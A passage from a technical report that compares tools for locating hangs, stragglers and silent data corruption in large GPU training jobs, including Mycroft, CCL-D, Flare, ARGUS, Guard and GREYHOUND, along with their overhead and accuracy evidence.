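| More sent than confirmed | Network fault | Receiver failed |
| All equal, but the collective is unfinished | GPU fault | None listed |

Comparing the two ends of a connection can settle some ambiguous cases. If the sender has unconfirmed chunks but the receiver's counts are all equal, the receiver is probably at fault.

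Mycroft's developers compared it with an ordinary profiler by shutting down one network card in a test job. The profiler, NVIDIA's Nsight Systems, records when each GPU program starts and ends, and it showed no difference between the GPUs. Mycroft's records showed that the affected rank had stopped before the others.

*An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) describes a similar way to tell network faults from GPU problems. Its library, VCCL, measures bandwidth and the amount of data waiting at the network card. When the developers disturbed the network, bandwidth fell and data piled up at the card. When they overloaded the GPU, bandwidth also fell, but no data piled up because the GPU was supplying less of it.

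Chunk counts are better for telling network problems from GPU problems than for telling hardware problems from code problems. A GPU may stop preparing chunks because it is defective or because another program is occupying it. *Mycroft* therefore suggests looking at either the GPU or the software when all the prepared chunks have arrived.

### Finding the first group to stall

A stall can spread through a whole cluster within a few hundred milliseconds because each rank belongs to several groups. An analysis program has to find the group where the stall began before comparing that group's ranks.

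Meta built this step into NCCLX, its communication library. According to *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), a component called CollTrace records every collective and the network transfers inside it. A second program, the Fault Analyzer, works out which collectives were waiting for others. It relies on some assumptions, because NCCLX can't track everything the GPU does outside the library. When a job on about 8,000 GPUs kept restarting because of a hardware failure, the analyzer identified the last all-reduce in the second data-parallel group as the first collective to fail.

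To reduce its workload, Mycroft checks only a sample of at most ten ranks every ten seconds, since a stall anywhere should soon spread to one of them. If a sampled rank has completed no collectives in that time, Mycroft retrieves the records it needs to find the affected group. It then looks for the rank that has completed the fewest operations. If no rank is behind, it picks the one that has transferred the least data.

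Operations other than collectives can also stall, so Mycroft triggers py-spy and the flight recorder too. If py-spy's stack traces show a rank stuck loading data, engineers look there first. If the flight recorder shows that the ranks are out of step, the problem is probably in how the program issued its collectives. If neither shows anything unusual, the fault is probably inside the communication library, where Mycroft's own records are most useful.

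### Rules for naming a rank

CCL-D, a system Gu and colleagues developed at Ant Group and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, counts the send and receive instructions that each GPU executes during a collective. The GPU writes the counts directly to the server's main memory, where a CPU thread reads them without interrupting the GPU. CCL-D also records the operation's name, the data size, and the algorithm and protocol NCCL used. The records take only 1,184 bytes per rank.

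If a collective lasts longer than five minutes, a central program compares the ranks in the group and applies three rules in order:

1. If a rank's operation counter has not advanced, that rank never entered the collective and is the source of the hang.
2. If all ranks entered but only some are stuck, the ranks ran inconsistent operations, and those that are not stuck are the source.
3. If all ranks are stuck, the cause is a hardware fault, and the rank with the fewest sends or receives is the source.

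When NCCL arranges ranks in a ring, they should all send and receive equally often. In a tree, a rank in the middle has more partners than one at the end, so CCL-D compares only ranks on the same level. It also ignores long-running all-reduces of less than four bytes, because programs use these to make ranks wait for each other.

Cui and colleagues' Flare, another Ant Group system, first compares call stacks to identify any rank stuck outside the collective in which the others are waiting. If all ranks are in the same collective, Flare uses a debugger to read each GPU's progress from its registers, as described earlier. This identifies the slowest connection, but the fault could still be in the link itself or in the GPU at either end.

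Flare works with unmodified NCCL because it uses the compiled code to find the right registers. CCL-D requires a modified communication library, which reports roughly the same information without a debugger. CCL-D is probably the better choice on a cluster with strict security because no program would need permission to read the training process's memory, though the operator would have to review and sign the modified library.

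### The tools that come with NCCL

RAS, NCCL's built-in status service, is easier to deploy than any of these systems. It runs one thread in every training process, and the threads connect to each other, so a single query covers the whole job. In an example from NVIDIA's description of NCCL 2.24, one of 32 processes has crashed. The reply lists rank 21 as missing and gives its process number, node address and GPU number.

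RAS has no rule for deciding which rank caused a hang, so a person or another program must interpret its replies. In Gu and colleagues' tests, it could identify only ranks that had not entered a collective, and it sometimes raised false alarms. Its CPU use also grew considerably with the number of ranks.

NCCL Inspector, a plugin that NVIDIA ships with NCCL 2.28, is mainly useful for jobs that are still making progress. It logs the size, duration and bandwidth of collectives, along with the rank and host. A collective that never finishes has no duration, so in a hang Inspector probably adds little to the flight recorder's evidence.

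*NIXT* (Jia, Das and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that loads the logs into a database. The logs from a run on 2,048 GPUs were 17.7 GB as text and 0.67 GB in the database. Loading them took under a minute, and the standard queries took less than 0.3 seconds each.

Jia and colleagues tested whether NIXT could locate a faulty host by comparing three small jobs on 16 GPUs. Two used a pool of hosts that included one known to be slow, and the third excluded it. In the jobs with the slow host, average bandwidth for the main collective was about a quarter to a third of normal. In one of them, two of the three groups that ran this collective fell to about 10 GB per second, compared with about 170 in the healthy job. The engineers could trace the problem to the right part of the cluster from these records, but they already knew which host was slow.

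### Speed, overhead and accuracy

The overhead of all these tools is small, but their developers measured it on jobs of very different sizes:

| Tool | Added training time | GPUs in the overhead test | Time to locate a hang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mycroft | 0.3% | 32 | Usually 15 seconds to detect, then up to a minute |
| CCL-D | Up to 0.95% | 16–48 | About 6 minutes |
| Flare | 0.43% on average for language and vision models | 64–1,024 | 29–309 seconds after detection, for a stuck collective |
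| NCCL RAS | Up to 0.45% | 16–48 | Needs a query and interpretation |
| NCCL Inspector | Under 2% | 16–2,048 | Not designed for hangs |

CCL-D spends five of its six minutes waiting and about one on analysis. Gu and colleagues chose the five-minute limit because checkpoints and other normal operations can take a long time. On their cluster, 97% of the cases that exceeded the limit never recovered. Mycroft reacts much sooner, but its developers warn that a GPU waiting normally for other ranks can look like a fault.

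Gu and colleagues compare their six minutes with an average of 47 hours for diagnosing a hang by hand, but that average comes from just four hangs in the month before they introduced CCL-D. Their earlier figures from a 1,000-GPU cluster, which cover slow communication as well as hangs, work out to a little over two hours per case. By that measure, CCL-D is about 20 times faster, rather than 470, which would still save a lot of GPU time.

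There is little evidence from the largest jobs. Gu and colleagues ran CCL-D for a year on a 4,000-GPU cluster, but their before-and-after comparison covers 36 incidents over two months, only three of them in jobs on more than 2,048 GPUs. Flare's times for diagnosing a stuck collective were measured on 16 GPUs running a test program that only communicated. Cui and colleagues expect the time to stay constant on larger clusters because the GPUs' registers can be read in parallel. That seems reasonable for reading the registers, but attaching a debugger to thousands of processes at once could cause other delays.

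Accuracy is harder to judge than speed. To test CCL-D, Gu and colleagues caused hangs on 16 GPUs by suspending processes, making ranks run inconsistent operations, and disabling network cards and GPUs. They report that CCL-D found the right rank for every type of hang, and their comparison shows that an automatic tool can distinguish some software faults from hardware faults. But they had designed CCL-D's categories around the same types of fault, and real hangs may not fit those categories as well.

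Mycroft's developers tested it with seven faults on 32 GPUs, including a dead network card, a power limit on the GPUs and an artificial delay in NCCL. Mycroft located all of them within 13 seconds. None of the seven was a bug in the training code, so these tests provide little evidence about whether Mycroft can distinguish hangs caused by code from hangs caused by machines.

Mycroft has also run on ByteDance's production clusters since October 2024. In November and December 2024 it detected 13,221 interruptions, including every abnormal job the engineers already knew about. It analysed 1,253 of them for a root cause and narrowed 705 of those down to a single network flow. This is good evidence that it can detect hangs and produce a short list of possible causes. It doesn't show how often those causes were correct, because the engineers couldn't establish the true cause of every incident.

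On a 10,000-GPU job, Mycroft produces about 3 TB of records a day. That is 60 times the 50 GB that RAND's SL5 example would allow out of an isolated network in a month. Mycroft's developers analyze the data on a single server and delete it after a day. That server would have to stay inside the protected network, but its result, a suspected rank and a type of fault, takes only a few bytes.

### Locating a fault and explaining it

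Papers on these tools often use "root cause" to mean the rank where the problem began. *Megatrace* (2026), for example, presents a system that pinpoints root causes by finding when and where a problem occurs. An operator can use this information to choose which node to evict, but not to tell whether evicting it will help.

Two cases in *Mycroft* show how similar patterns can have different causes. In the first, some ranks were waiting in a broadcast for a partner that had not joined. Stack traces showed that the partner was stuck loading data. In the second, one rank had not launched any collective while the others waited in an all-gather, and the cause was a broken GPU. CCL-D's first rule would presumably identify the right rank both times and show that it had never entered the collective. That wouldn't be enough to tell whether to repair the data loading or replace the GPU.

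In the third case, a user's misconfigured training framework caused a deadlock. Each rank belonged to two groups. Some ranks had started an all-reduce in one group and were waiting for partners that were stuck in an all-gather in the other. A program that checked only the first group would identify the ranks in the all-gather as the cause, although every GPU was healthy. The flight recorder's data from both groups showed the deadlock.

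CCL-D's second rule could also misclassify a network fault as a bug. PyTorch's developers found that network faults often leave some ranks finished and others stuck. The rule would classify this as inconsistent operations and identify the finished ranks as the cause. CCL-D could avoid this error by checking whether the stored operation names and data sizes differ. If it doesn't, some of the 58.9% of hangs that Gu and colleagues attribute to inconsistent operations may have been network faults.

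Even when the fault is clearly in a machine, its cause may be unknown. Cui and colleagues list 127 errors that Flare detected, and the largest category, with 37 cases, is "Faulty GPU (Unknown)". They sort all 127 into operating-system, GPU and network errors, with no category for bugs in the training code, so the list can't be used to compare how often machines and code are at fault.

Additional records can explain some of these cases. Jia and colleagues say that NIXT can show which host is slow but can't confirm whether the cause is a damaged link, overheating or a failing device. They recommend combining its results with temperature readings and error counts from the GPUs and the network, but leave that to future work. Software on many clusters already collects these readings and counts, so an engineer wouldn't need a shell to see them.

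Other cases need an experiment. In a 2,048-GPU training run, Jia and colleagues found that the bandwidth of two common collectives varied two to five times as much as when they ran the same collectives alone on the same cluster. Average bandwidth was nearly the same, which suggests the machines weren't the cause. The software might have been scheduling collectives unevenly, or computation might have been competing with communication. The recorded data can't separate these explanations, so Jia and colleagues plan to replay the recorded sequence of collectives outside the training job.

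Operators can often get training running again before they know what caused a fault. In another ByteDance job, Mycroft traced a slowdown across two overlapping groups to one GPU that was consistently late in copying data. Operators replaced the GPU and training resumed. Later hardware checks ruled out its memory as the source of the fault but did not find the actual cause. Delaying the diagnosis works less well when the cause is a bug in the code, because the next hang may look like another bad machine.

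## Whether tools can find what slows a run down

A slowdown is harder to diagnose than a hang because the job keeps running. When a job hangs, PyTorch's timer runs out after ten minutes and the ranks stay where they stopped, so software can compare them. A slow job doesn't trigger the timer because every collective still finishes, usually within seconds. The ranks also complete each step together, so step times and GPU utilisation get worse on all of them at once.

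### Why every rank looks slow

Suppose 1,000 ranks each spend 8 seconds of a step computing and 2 seconds exchanging gradients. One GPU then overheats and takes 20% longer to compute, while the other 999 wait for it:

| | 999 healthy ranks | Slow rank |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 8.0 s | 9.6 s |
| Waiting | 1.6 s | 0 s |
| Exchanging gradients | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| Whole step | 11.6 s | 11.6 s |

The step takes 16% longer, so the job wastes 13.8% of its time (1.6 / 11.6), although the cluster has lost less than 0.02% of its computing power. Timing the all-reduce can point to the wrong ranks, because an ordinary timer includes time spent waiting for other ranks. The all-reduce appears to take 3.6 seconds on the healthy ranks and only 2 on the slow one. To find the slow rank, a tool has to time computation separately and compare ranks that do the same work.

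*GREYHOUND* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a real job much like this one, on four GPUs. Heat had made one GPU 20% slower, and utilisation was low on all four. In another job, utilisation also fell on all four GPUs, but a quick test found nothing wrong with any of them. The cause was other programs on the same server taking up CPU time. An engineer could not have distinguished the two causes from the utilisation charts.

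Engineers also often don't know how fast a job should be. If it suddenly slows down, they can compare it with its own earlier steps. If it was slow from the start, they would need a similar job for comparison, but other jobs may have a different model, data or number of GPUs.

### How common slowdowns are

Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, examined 3,079 language-model training jobs that ran at ByteDance between January and May 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs. They wanted to know how long each job would have taken if no rank had been slower than its peers. Rerunning thousands of jobs was out of the question, so they simulated them from recorded timings:

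1. ByteDance's profiler samples about one step in ten and notes when each rank starts and finishes its main computations and data transfers.
2. The simulator gives comparable operations the same duration. For computation this is the average. For transfers it is the median, because a few extremely long transfers would distort an average. Time spent waiting for a partner to join doesn't count as part of a transfer.
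3. The simulator then replays the job, starting each operation as soon as the operations it depends on have finished.

The slowdown is S = T / T_ideal, where T is the job's simulated time with its real durations and T_ideal is the time with equal durations. The wasted share of GPU time is 1 − 1/S. The example above gives S = 1.16 and 13.8% waste. To check the method, Lin and colleagues slowed one rank of a test job by three amounts. The job took 1.16, 1.40 and 2.03 times as long as normal, and the simulator's estimates were 1.21, 1.42 and 1.98.

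They found that 42.5% of jobs were at least 10% slower than the ideal, and that slow ranks wasted 10.4% of all GPU hours. About 1% of jobs wasted 45% or more of their GPU hours. Within a slow job, most steps were slow by about the same amount, which suggests that the causes were persistent.

Bad machines were rarely the main cause. When the simulator corrected only the slowest 3% of ranks, this recovered more than half of the lost time in just 1.7% of the slow jobs. Those few jobs were hit hard, though, and took 3.04 times as long as they should have, compared with an average of 1.28. Most of the other slow jobs had healthy machines with uneven work or badly timed pauses:

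- The last stage of a pipeline also has to calculate the loss, which in one test took over nine times as long as an ordinary layer of the model. This stage caused most of the delay in 39.3% of slow jobs. Moving layers to other stages by hand made the test job 9.9% faster, but the last stage was still the slowest.
- Texts of different lengths need different amounts of computation, even when each rank gets the same total amount of text. The cost of attention, the part of the model that relates words to each other, grows with the square of a text's length. One text of 32,000 tokens (word fragments) therefore needs 32 times as much of this computation as 32 texts of 1,000 tokens. Uneven lengths affected 21.4% of slow jobs. In a prototype, distributing the texts more evenly raised the speed of one job by 23.9%.
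- Python's garbage collection, which also slowed the run described in *MegaScale*, pauses each process at a different moment, and every pause holds up the whole job. Making all processes pause together, once every 500 steps, made one large job 12.6% faster.

The simulation compares ranks with each other, so it would miss inefficient code that slows all of them equally. ByteDance's health checks had also removed many bad machines before they could slow a job. The study covers only 38.2% of jobs and 56.4% of GPU hours because of corrupt records, short jobs and other problems. Lin and colleagues think the study may understate the slowdowns.

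Lablup cites this study alongside a higher figure, that 59% of large jobs on clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs suffer from stragglers. That figure comes from *GREYHOUND*, and refers to 16 of 27 jobs on a single cluster:

| | Lin and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | ByteDance, used only for training | Over 10,000 GPUs, shared with other kinds of work |
| Jobs | 3,079 on at least 128 GPUs | 27 on 512 to 1,024 GPUs |
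| Method | Simulation | Manual inspection |
| What counts | At least 10% slower than the ideal | A drop in speed during the job |
| Share affected | 42.5% | 59% |
| Main cause | Uneven work | Network congestion |

With only 27 jobs, the 95% confidence interval for the 59% runs from about 40% to 75%, so the two shares may not differ, but the causes clearly do. Network congestion alone explained 13 of the 16 slow jobs in *GREYHOUND*, and the other three had several problems at once. Wu and colleagues also ran small test jobs across the same cluster. Only six of 392 jobs on a single node slowed down, compared with 43 of 107 jobs on four nodes, and congestion caused 42 of those 43 slowdowns. This is good evidence that the shared network was the main source of slowdowns. ByteDance's training cluster has spare network capacity, and Lin and colleagues saw no slowdowns there from jobs competing for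 the network.

The two lists of causes also differ partly because the studies used different methods. Lin and colleagues object that *Falcon* (2024), an earlier version of the *GREYHOUND* study, overlooks slowdowns that affect most of a job's steps, which were the more common kind in their own data. An operator therefore can't assume that either list applies to another cluster, and needs tools for both kinds of slowdown.

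### Sudden drops and lasting slowdowns

Flare, the Ant Group system that also diagnoses hangs, handles the two kinds of slowdown separately. Cui and colleagues trace sudden drops in speed mostly to hardware, such as overheated GPUs or an unstable network. Flare measures how quickly a job consumes its training data and compares this with the job's earlier steps. If the speed drops, it checks whether some ranks are running the same computation more slowly than others, and whether collectives have less bandwidth than in earlier measurements. When the bandwidth is low, Flare tests smaller and smaller sets of machines until it finds the faulty ones.

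Lasting slowdowns come mostly from software changes and may have no faster period for comparison, so Flare uses finer timings. One is the issue latency of a GPU kernel, the time between the CPU issuing the kernel and the GPU starting it. In a healthy job, the CPU works ahead and kernels wait in a queue, which lengthens the latency. If the CPU pauses, the GPU empties the queue and goes idle, and the next kernel starts almost as soon as the CPU issues it. Many very short latencies are therefore a sign that GPUs have been waiting for the CPU.

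Flare compares a job's latencies with those of healthy past jobs that used the same training framework at a similar scale. It measures the difference with the Wasserstein distance, which is the area between the two cumulative distribution curves. Flare issues a warning if this distance is larger than the greatest distance between healthy jobs.

It times only the operations that usually dominate training, so Cui and colleagues added two measures, called void percentages, for everything else:

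V_inter = T_inter / T_step

V_minority = T_minority / (T_step − T_inter)

T_step is the length of a step. T_inter is the gap around data loading, from the last traced kernel before it to the first one after it. T_minority is the time in the rest of the step when the GPU is busy with kernels that Flare doesn't trace.

These measures can reveal slowdowns that are too small to notice otherwise. In a job on 256 GPUs, a developer had left a built-in timer on, which made the CPU repeatedly stop and wait for the GPU to take exact times. Turning the timer off raised utilisation from 41.4% to 42.5%, a gain too small to stand out from normal variation in speed. Another job became 41% less efficient after its developers switched from texts of 4,000 tokens to 64,000. The work in one data preparation step grew with the square of the text length, so texts 16 times as long needed 256 times the work. V_inter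 rose, and Flare correctly identified the data loader as the cause.

Over one week, Flare reported 11 lasting slowdowns among 113 jobs, and a manual check confirmed nine. One of the two false alarms came from a model trained on images of very different sizes, where uneven work was normal. Cui and colleagues then adjusted the thresholds, and the two types of job that had caused false alarms no longer did. But Flare needs records from similar jobs to detect lasting slowdowns, so it can't detect them after a major change to a model's architecture until it has collected new records.

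Flare has run on a cluster of 6,000 GPUs for over eight months. On a job with 1,536 GPUs, it produced 1.5 MB of logs per GPU, about 2.3 GB in total.

### Following a slowdown down to one kernel

Flare can't name a slow kernel that isn't on its list. Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, describe a system at the Chinese technology company Tencent that records every kernel in the training processes for as long as the job runs. It has five levels:

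| Level | What it examines | Who does it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Step times over the course of the job | Software | Seconds |
| 2 | The time ranks with the same role spend in each phase of a step | Software | Seconds |
| 3 | The time those ranks spend in each kernel | Software | Minutes |
| 4 | A detailed timeline of a few ranks | Engineer | On demand |
| 5 | CPU stack traces | Engineer | On demand |

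Level 1 of ARGUS looks for brief spikes in step time and for a point where it rises and stays higher. Level 2 calculates the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the ranks' times divided by their average, and treats 0.05 or more as a severe imbalance. This measure is less sensitive to a single slow rank in larger groups. If one rank is 20% slower than the rest, the coefficient is about 0.07 in a group of eight but only 0.006 in a group of 1,000, which ARGUS would class as balanced. ARGUS also calculates how many standard deviations each rank is from the average, and the slow rank would stand out clearly on that measure in the larger group.

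Level 3 has to shrink the data, because the kernel records alone come to about 10 MB per rank per step. ARGUS sorts the executions of each kernel into groups of similar duration and keeps only the count, median and 99th percentile for each group, which reduces the 10 MB to 2.7 KB. From these numbers it reconstructs an approximate distribution for each rank and, like Flare, compares distributions by their Wasserstein distance. It flags a rank as suspect if its distribution is far from all the others.

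In a job on about 500 GPUs that was consistently slower than expected, levels 1 and 2 detected nothing, but level 3 detected that the times for three kinds of transfer differed sharply between groups of ranks. A detailed timeline showed that one group was slow in two of these kinds, and that other groups took longer on the third only because they were waiting for the slow group. Engineers ran a communication test on the slow group's nodes and found faulty internal connections in two machines. ByteDance's engineers would probably have had to find this fault by testing too, but Tencent's engineers could use ARGUS to narrow the test to a few nodes.

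All this tracing slowed training by less than 2% in tests on 8 and 32 GPUs. Tencent has used ARGUS for more than six months on a cluster of over 10,000 GPUs, but Zhou and colleagues don't report the overhead at that scale. General-purpose profilers caused far more problems when left on throughout the same tests. PyTorch's profiler made steps 20 to 44% longer and eventually ran out of memory. With NVIDIA's Nsight Systems, the 8-GPU job produced a NaN at the tenth step and the 32-GPU job hung. Neither happened without the profiler.

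The summaries are still large for a cluster that restricts outgoing data. On 10,000 GPUs they total about 2.7 GB per minute, which would use up the monthly 50 GB allowance in RAND's SL5 example in under 20 minutes. The analysis would have to stay inside the protected network, as with Mycroft's records.

### Two slow jobs at Tencent

A Tencent job training an image-and-text model on about 4,000 GPUs slowed from about 4 seconds per step to more than 200. Level 1 detected that the slowdown was lasting. Level 2 then compared ranks with the same role and flagged copies 656 and 657 of the model, out of roughly 2,000.

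Each copy was split across two GPUs, and a chart of all the ranks showed that all four GPUs were extremely slow. Healthy ranks spent 6 to 16 milliseconds in the attention phase, while the worst ranks in these two copies took 2,252 and 2,022 milliseconds. Another phase took 480 to 726 milliseconds instead of 4 to 6. GPUs exchange no data in either phase, so the slow ranks could not have been waiting for other ranks, and the fault had to be on the affected nodes. The job returned to normal speed once those nodes were removed. Zhou and colleagues don't explain why the GPUs had slowed down, but the operators didn't need to know the cause to remove the nodes.

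The other job ran on about 10,000 GPUs, and each step went from taking about 30 seconds to over 90. Tencent's separate hardware monitoring reported "server port down" on one of the affected nodes. This looked like the obvious cause, and the operations staff scheduled a network repair.

ARGUS's records instead showed eight ranks taking about 5.7 times the group average in a phase that only computes. The job used a mixture-of-experts model, in which different GPUs hold different specialised parts of the model and pass data to each other. The eight slow ranks exchanged data with 24 others, so all 32 arrived late at the next collective, in which they combined gradients with other groups. The other groups were already waiting, so the late group spent the least time in the collective, like the slow rank in the example at the start. A bad network connection should have made the group's time there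 longer.

Operators replaced the affected nodes instead of repairing the network, and the speed recovered immediately. The recovery alone doesn't prove the port was harmless, because replacing the nodes also removed the port. The slow computation is better evidence that it was, since a network fault would not directly slow a phase in which no data is sent. The hardware monitor may have been correct about the port but still misled the staff about the cause of the slowdown.

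ARGUS can also miss a straggler. In another job on about 4,000 GPUs, one rank needed 173 milliseconds for a computation that took its peers 92, and none of the automatic levels raised an alarm. The job's images varied so much in shape that twofold to threefold differences in computation time were normal. An engineer found the rank by looking through the charts.

### Machines that pass their tests

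Ordinary health checks can find a broken GPU but often pass one that has only become slower. Engineers at Amazon call such machines grey nodes, and *Guard* gives several causes. GPUs slow down to avoid overheating. In one example, a GPU at 50 °C ran at 1.93 GHz, while another at 77 °C ran at 1.38 GHz. A failed network card can also go unnoticed because NCCL sends the data through another GPU's card. A short communication test still passes, but the second card carries twice the traffic. In one job, this lengthened each step from 8.4 to 8.7 seconds.

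Amazon's system, also called Guard, monitors temperature, clock speed, power use and network errors during training. It compares each node with others in the same job and flags it only if several readings remain unusual for some time. What happens next depends mainly on how much the training step has slowed:

- If there is no effect on speed, the node stays in the job and Guard monitors it more closely.
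- If steps are about 10% slower for a sustained period, Guard waits until the next checkpoint before acting.
- If steps are at least 20% slower, Guard restarts the job immediately with a replacement node.

The overheated GPU in the earlier example made steps 16% longer, so Guard would presumably wait for the next checkpoint.

Nodes taken out of the job then undergo one to two hours of tests. Guard measures the sustained speed of each GPU and the bandwidth between pairs of GPUs in the node. It also has pairs of nodes exchange data. Amazon's engineers also tried groups of four and eight nodes, but two were enough to expose most network problems. A node returns to service only if it passes. If the same node comes back for testing three times within a week, a person marks it for replacement.

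The long tests matter because Guard often flags healthy nodes. It flagged 12.4% of healthy samples and missed 7.8% of grey ones. *MegaScale* found that about 0.5% of machines were slow. If the same share of 1,000 nodes at Amazon were slow, and Guard's error rates applied once to each node, it would flag about 123 healthy nodes and fewer than five slow ones. An operator who permanently replaced every flagged node would discard mostly healthy nodes.

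Amazon reports that average step time fell from 17 to 10 seconds on a training run with thousands of GPUs, and that variation between runs fell from 20% to 1%. The average time between failures rose from 6.6 hours with standard tests to 16.7 hours with the full system. These gains are large, but Guard probably doesn't account for all of them, because other things may have changed during the several months of production work they come from. The same engineers found that CPU settings alone could make a difference of up to 15%. Utilisation started at 5% and reached 17%, so a job that already runs well would probably gain much less.

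### Which slowdowns software can fix

Software is most likely to act on its own when the fix is to replace a machine. Guard and ByteDance's ByteRobust both replace machines automatically. Wan and colleagues designed ByteRobust to evict the parallel group that stands out most often in repeated stack traces. NIXT only helps engineers find the slow host.

Replacing a machine isn't always worth the interruption. In the example with 1,000 ranks, the job loses 1.6 of every 11.6 seconds, so a ten-minute restart would save time only if the slowdown was going to last more than about 72 minutes. Slowdowns in the large jobs Wu and colleagues studied also happened to last 72 minutes on average, but nobody can tell at the start how long a particular one will last.

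GREYHOUND, the system they built, therefore does nothing at first. If the slowdown continues, it gives slow GPUs less work, then moves heavy traffic away from congested connections, and finally restarts the job. It makes each change once the slowdown has wasted as much time as the change would take. Suppose four copies of a model each process ten pieces of data per training step at one second per piece, and one copy slows to 1.25 seconds per piece. The step then takes 12.5 seconds. Giving the slow copy eight pieces and the others 11, 11 and 10 reduces that to 11 seconds.

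Wu and colleagues tested GREYHOUND on 256 GPUs by deliberately causing 12 slowdowns with hardware and network problems. It detected all of them, in 10.56 seconds on average. The slowdowns cut the job's speed from 37.4 to 18.9 steps per minute without GREYHOUND, but only to 29.8 with it. Problems in production are less clear-cut, so the test doesn't show how well GREYHOUND would handle them.

Slowdowns caused by code or uneven work mostly end in a report:

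| Slowdown | Response | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Slow node that makes steps at least 20% longer | Restart with another node | Guard |
| Temporary congestion or a slow GPU | Move traffic or work, restart if necessary | GREYHOUND, in tests |
| Slow node or connection found by ARGUS | Remove or repair the node | Operators |
| Unnecessary waiting or slow data loading | Change the training code | The team that owns the code, after a report from Flare |
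| Uneven pipeline stages or text lengths | Divide the work differently | Engineers, after an alert from ByteDance's monitor |

On ByteDance's cluster, the problems in the last two rows were far more common than bad machines. Lin and colleagues turned part of their simulator into a monitor called SMon, which draws a coloured grid showing how much each rank slows the job. A bad machine, an overloaded pipeline stage and uneven text lengths each produce a different pattern. In its first month, SMon helped engineers find three cases of faulty machines, one of uneven text lengths and one of uneven stages. It alerts the engineers on duty, who must recognise the pattern and decide what to do.

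Ant Group also leaves the decision to people. Flare sends hardware problems to the operations team and probable code problems to the team that wrote the code, but it never stops a job because of a suspected lasting slowdown. Cui and colleagues chose this policy because such slowdowns are hard to confirm, even with historical data. That seems sensible, since a slow job is still making progress and a false alarm would interrupt it needlessly. In one week, sending each report to the right team reduced the number of recurring problems that several teams had to work on together by 63.5%.

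Even a known remedy can be risky to apply automatically. ByteDance's method of making all Python processes free memory together is off by default because the right interval differs for every job. If the interval is too long, the job can run out of memory and crash.

None of these reports requires an engineer to log in to a node. The remedy is usually a change to the code or its settings, which can go through the same review as any other change. Engineers can also collect more detail later, though they may have to rerun the job to get it. In most slow jobs at ByteDance, nearly every step was slow, so tracing a few more steps would show the problem again. In a few of ByteDance's jobs, the existing traces suggested that PyTorch was constantly requesting and releasing GPU memory. To confirm this, Lin and colleagues reran the job with detailed memory tracing.

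## Whether tools can detect a run that computes wrong numbers

A job can pass every health check, run at full speed and still compute wrong numbers. Its collectives finish on time, so neither PyTorch's timer nor a monitor that compares step times will raise an alarm. The cause may be a bug, bad data, or silent data corruption in the hardware. To detect such an error, a tool needs a way to determine what the result should have been. Most published tools compute the same thing twice and compare the results.

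### Why a faulty GPU looks healthy

A GPU that makes arithmetic mistakes may show nothing unusual in the error counters and temperatures that health checks read. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) explains that GPUs can correct many errors in stored data, but this protection does not cover the circuits that do the arithmetic. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 GPUs from ByteDance's clusters with confirmed faults of this kind. Their clock speeds and temperatures were no different from those of healthy GPUs, and their memory error counts were unrelated to the wrong results.

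Many of these faults appear only under particular conditions. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model 50 times on one faulty GPU with identical settings, and the loss went wrong in only one run. They traced the fault to a matrix multiplication and repeated that multiplication 920,000 times. The right answer was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU occasionally returned a number close to zero, a large number with the opposite sign, or infinity. The errors occurred only when the inputs were in certain ranges, so a test with other inputs could run for a long time without finding the fault.

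Testing every GPU before the run is not enough either, because GPUs wear out. Only 25% of the faults that Zheng and colleagues tracked showed up in tests before deployment, and 40% appeared around a year after deployment. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, a study from Amazon, warns that a healthy node can start producing errors partway through a long job.

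### How one wrong gradient reaches every rank

Suppose four copies of a model calculate gradients of 0.2, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 for the same weight. The all-reduce adds these up and gives each copy the sum, 0.5. If a faulty GPU turns 0.3 into −0.3, the sum becomes −0.1, and all four copies move the weight in the wrong direction. Their weights remain identical, so comparing them afterwards does not detect the error. At the next step, every copy starts from the wrong value, and the error spreads to other weights.

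Wrong numbers often have little visible effect on the loss. Zheng and colleagues changed 10% of the values in a training job by up to 10%. At first the loss differed from that of an unmodified run by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training went on. In ByteDance's recorded cases, monitoring the loss and the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) would have caught only 25% of the defective GPUs.

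In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), researchers at Amazon and Harvard trained models on faulty nodes. The loss stayed close to normal, but the weights drifted from those of a correct run. It is unclear how much this drift harms the finished model. NVIDIA's *Silent Errors in Large Scale LLM Training*, a conference talk announcement, calls the effect on large training runs "poorly understood".

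Two academic groups have tried to limit the damage. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that hardware faults could cause NaNs, brief spikes in the loss, or lasting changes to the weights. They built a lightweight detector that flags suspicious weight updates, and showed that recomputing the latest step can repair much of the harm. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, injected faults into different parts of a model. When faults occurred while the model was processing its input, the lasting damage came from the calculations that determine which words attention relates to each other. Their system repeats these calculations and monitors others, which slows training by 1.65% to 6.76%. Both groups used models of about a billion parameters or fewer, so their results don't show how well the methods would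 work on a run with thousands of GPUs.

### Five days without an answer

Software can also corrupt numbers silently. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance job that was training a model for images and text on about a thousand GPUs. After more than 3,000 steps, an alert reported an unusual gradient norm. Expert developers spent five days rerunning the job with different settings and GPU kernels but made no progress.

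The cause was a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on the order in which threads run. It was in a kernel that calculates gradients for the embedding, the table that holds a list of numbers for each token. With certain rare combinations of tokens, the kernel corrupted a few rows of one GPU's part of the table, and other GPUs then used these rows in the next step.

Up to step 3,080, the job's loss exactly matched a correct run's. At step 3,081 it differed by about 0.00001, far too little to notice on a chart. By the time the difference was visible, most of the GPUs held wrong values.

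Rerunning the job had confused the developers further, because the symptoms appeared at a different step and in different layers each time. The symptoms appeared in the forward pass, in which the model processes its input, and the developers had looked for the cause there. But the race had happened in the previous step's backward pass, which calculates the gradients.

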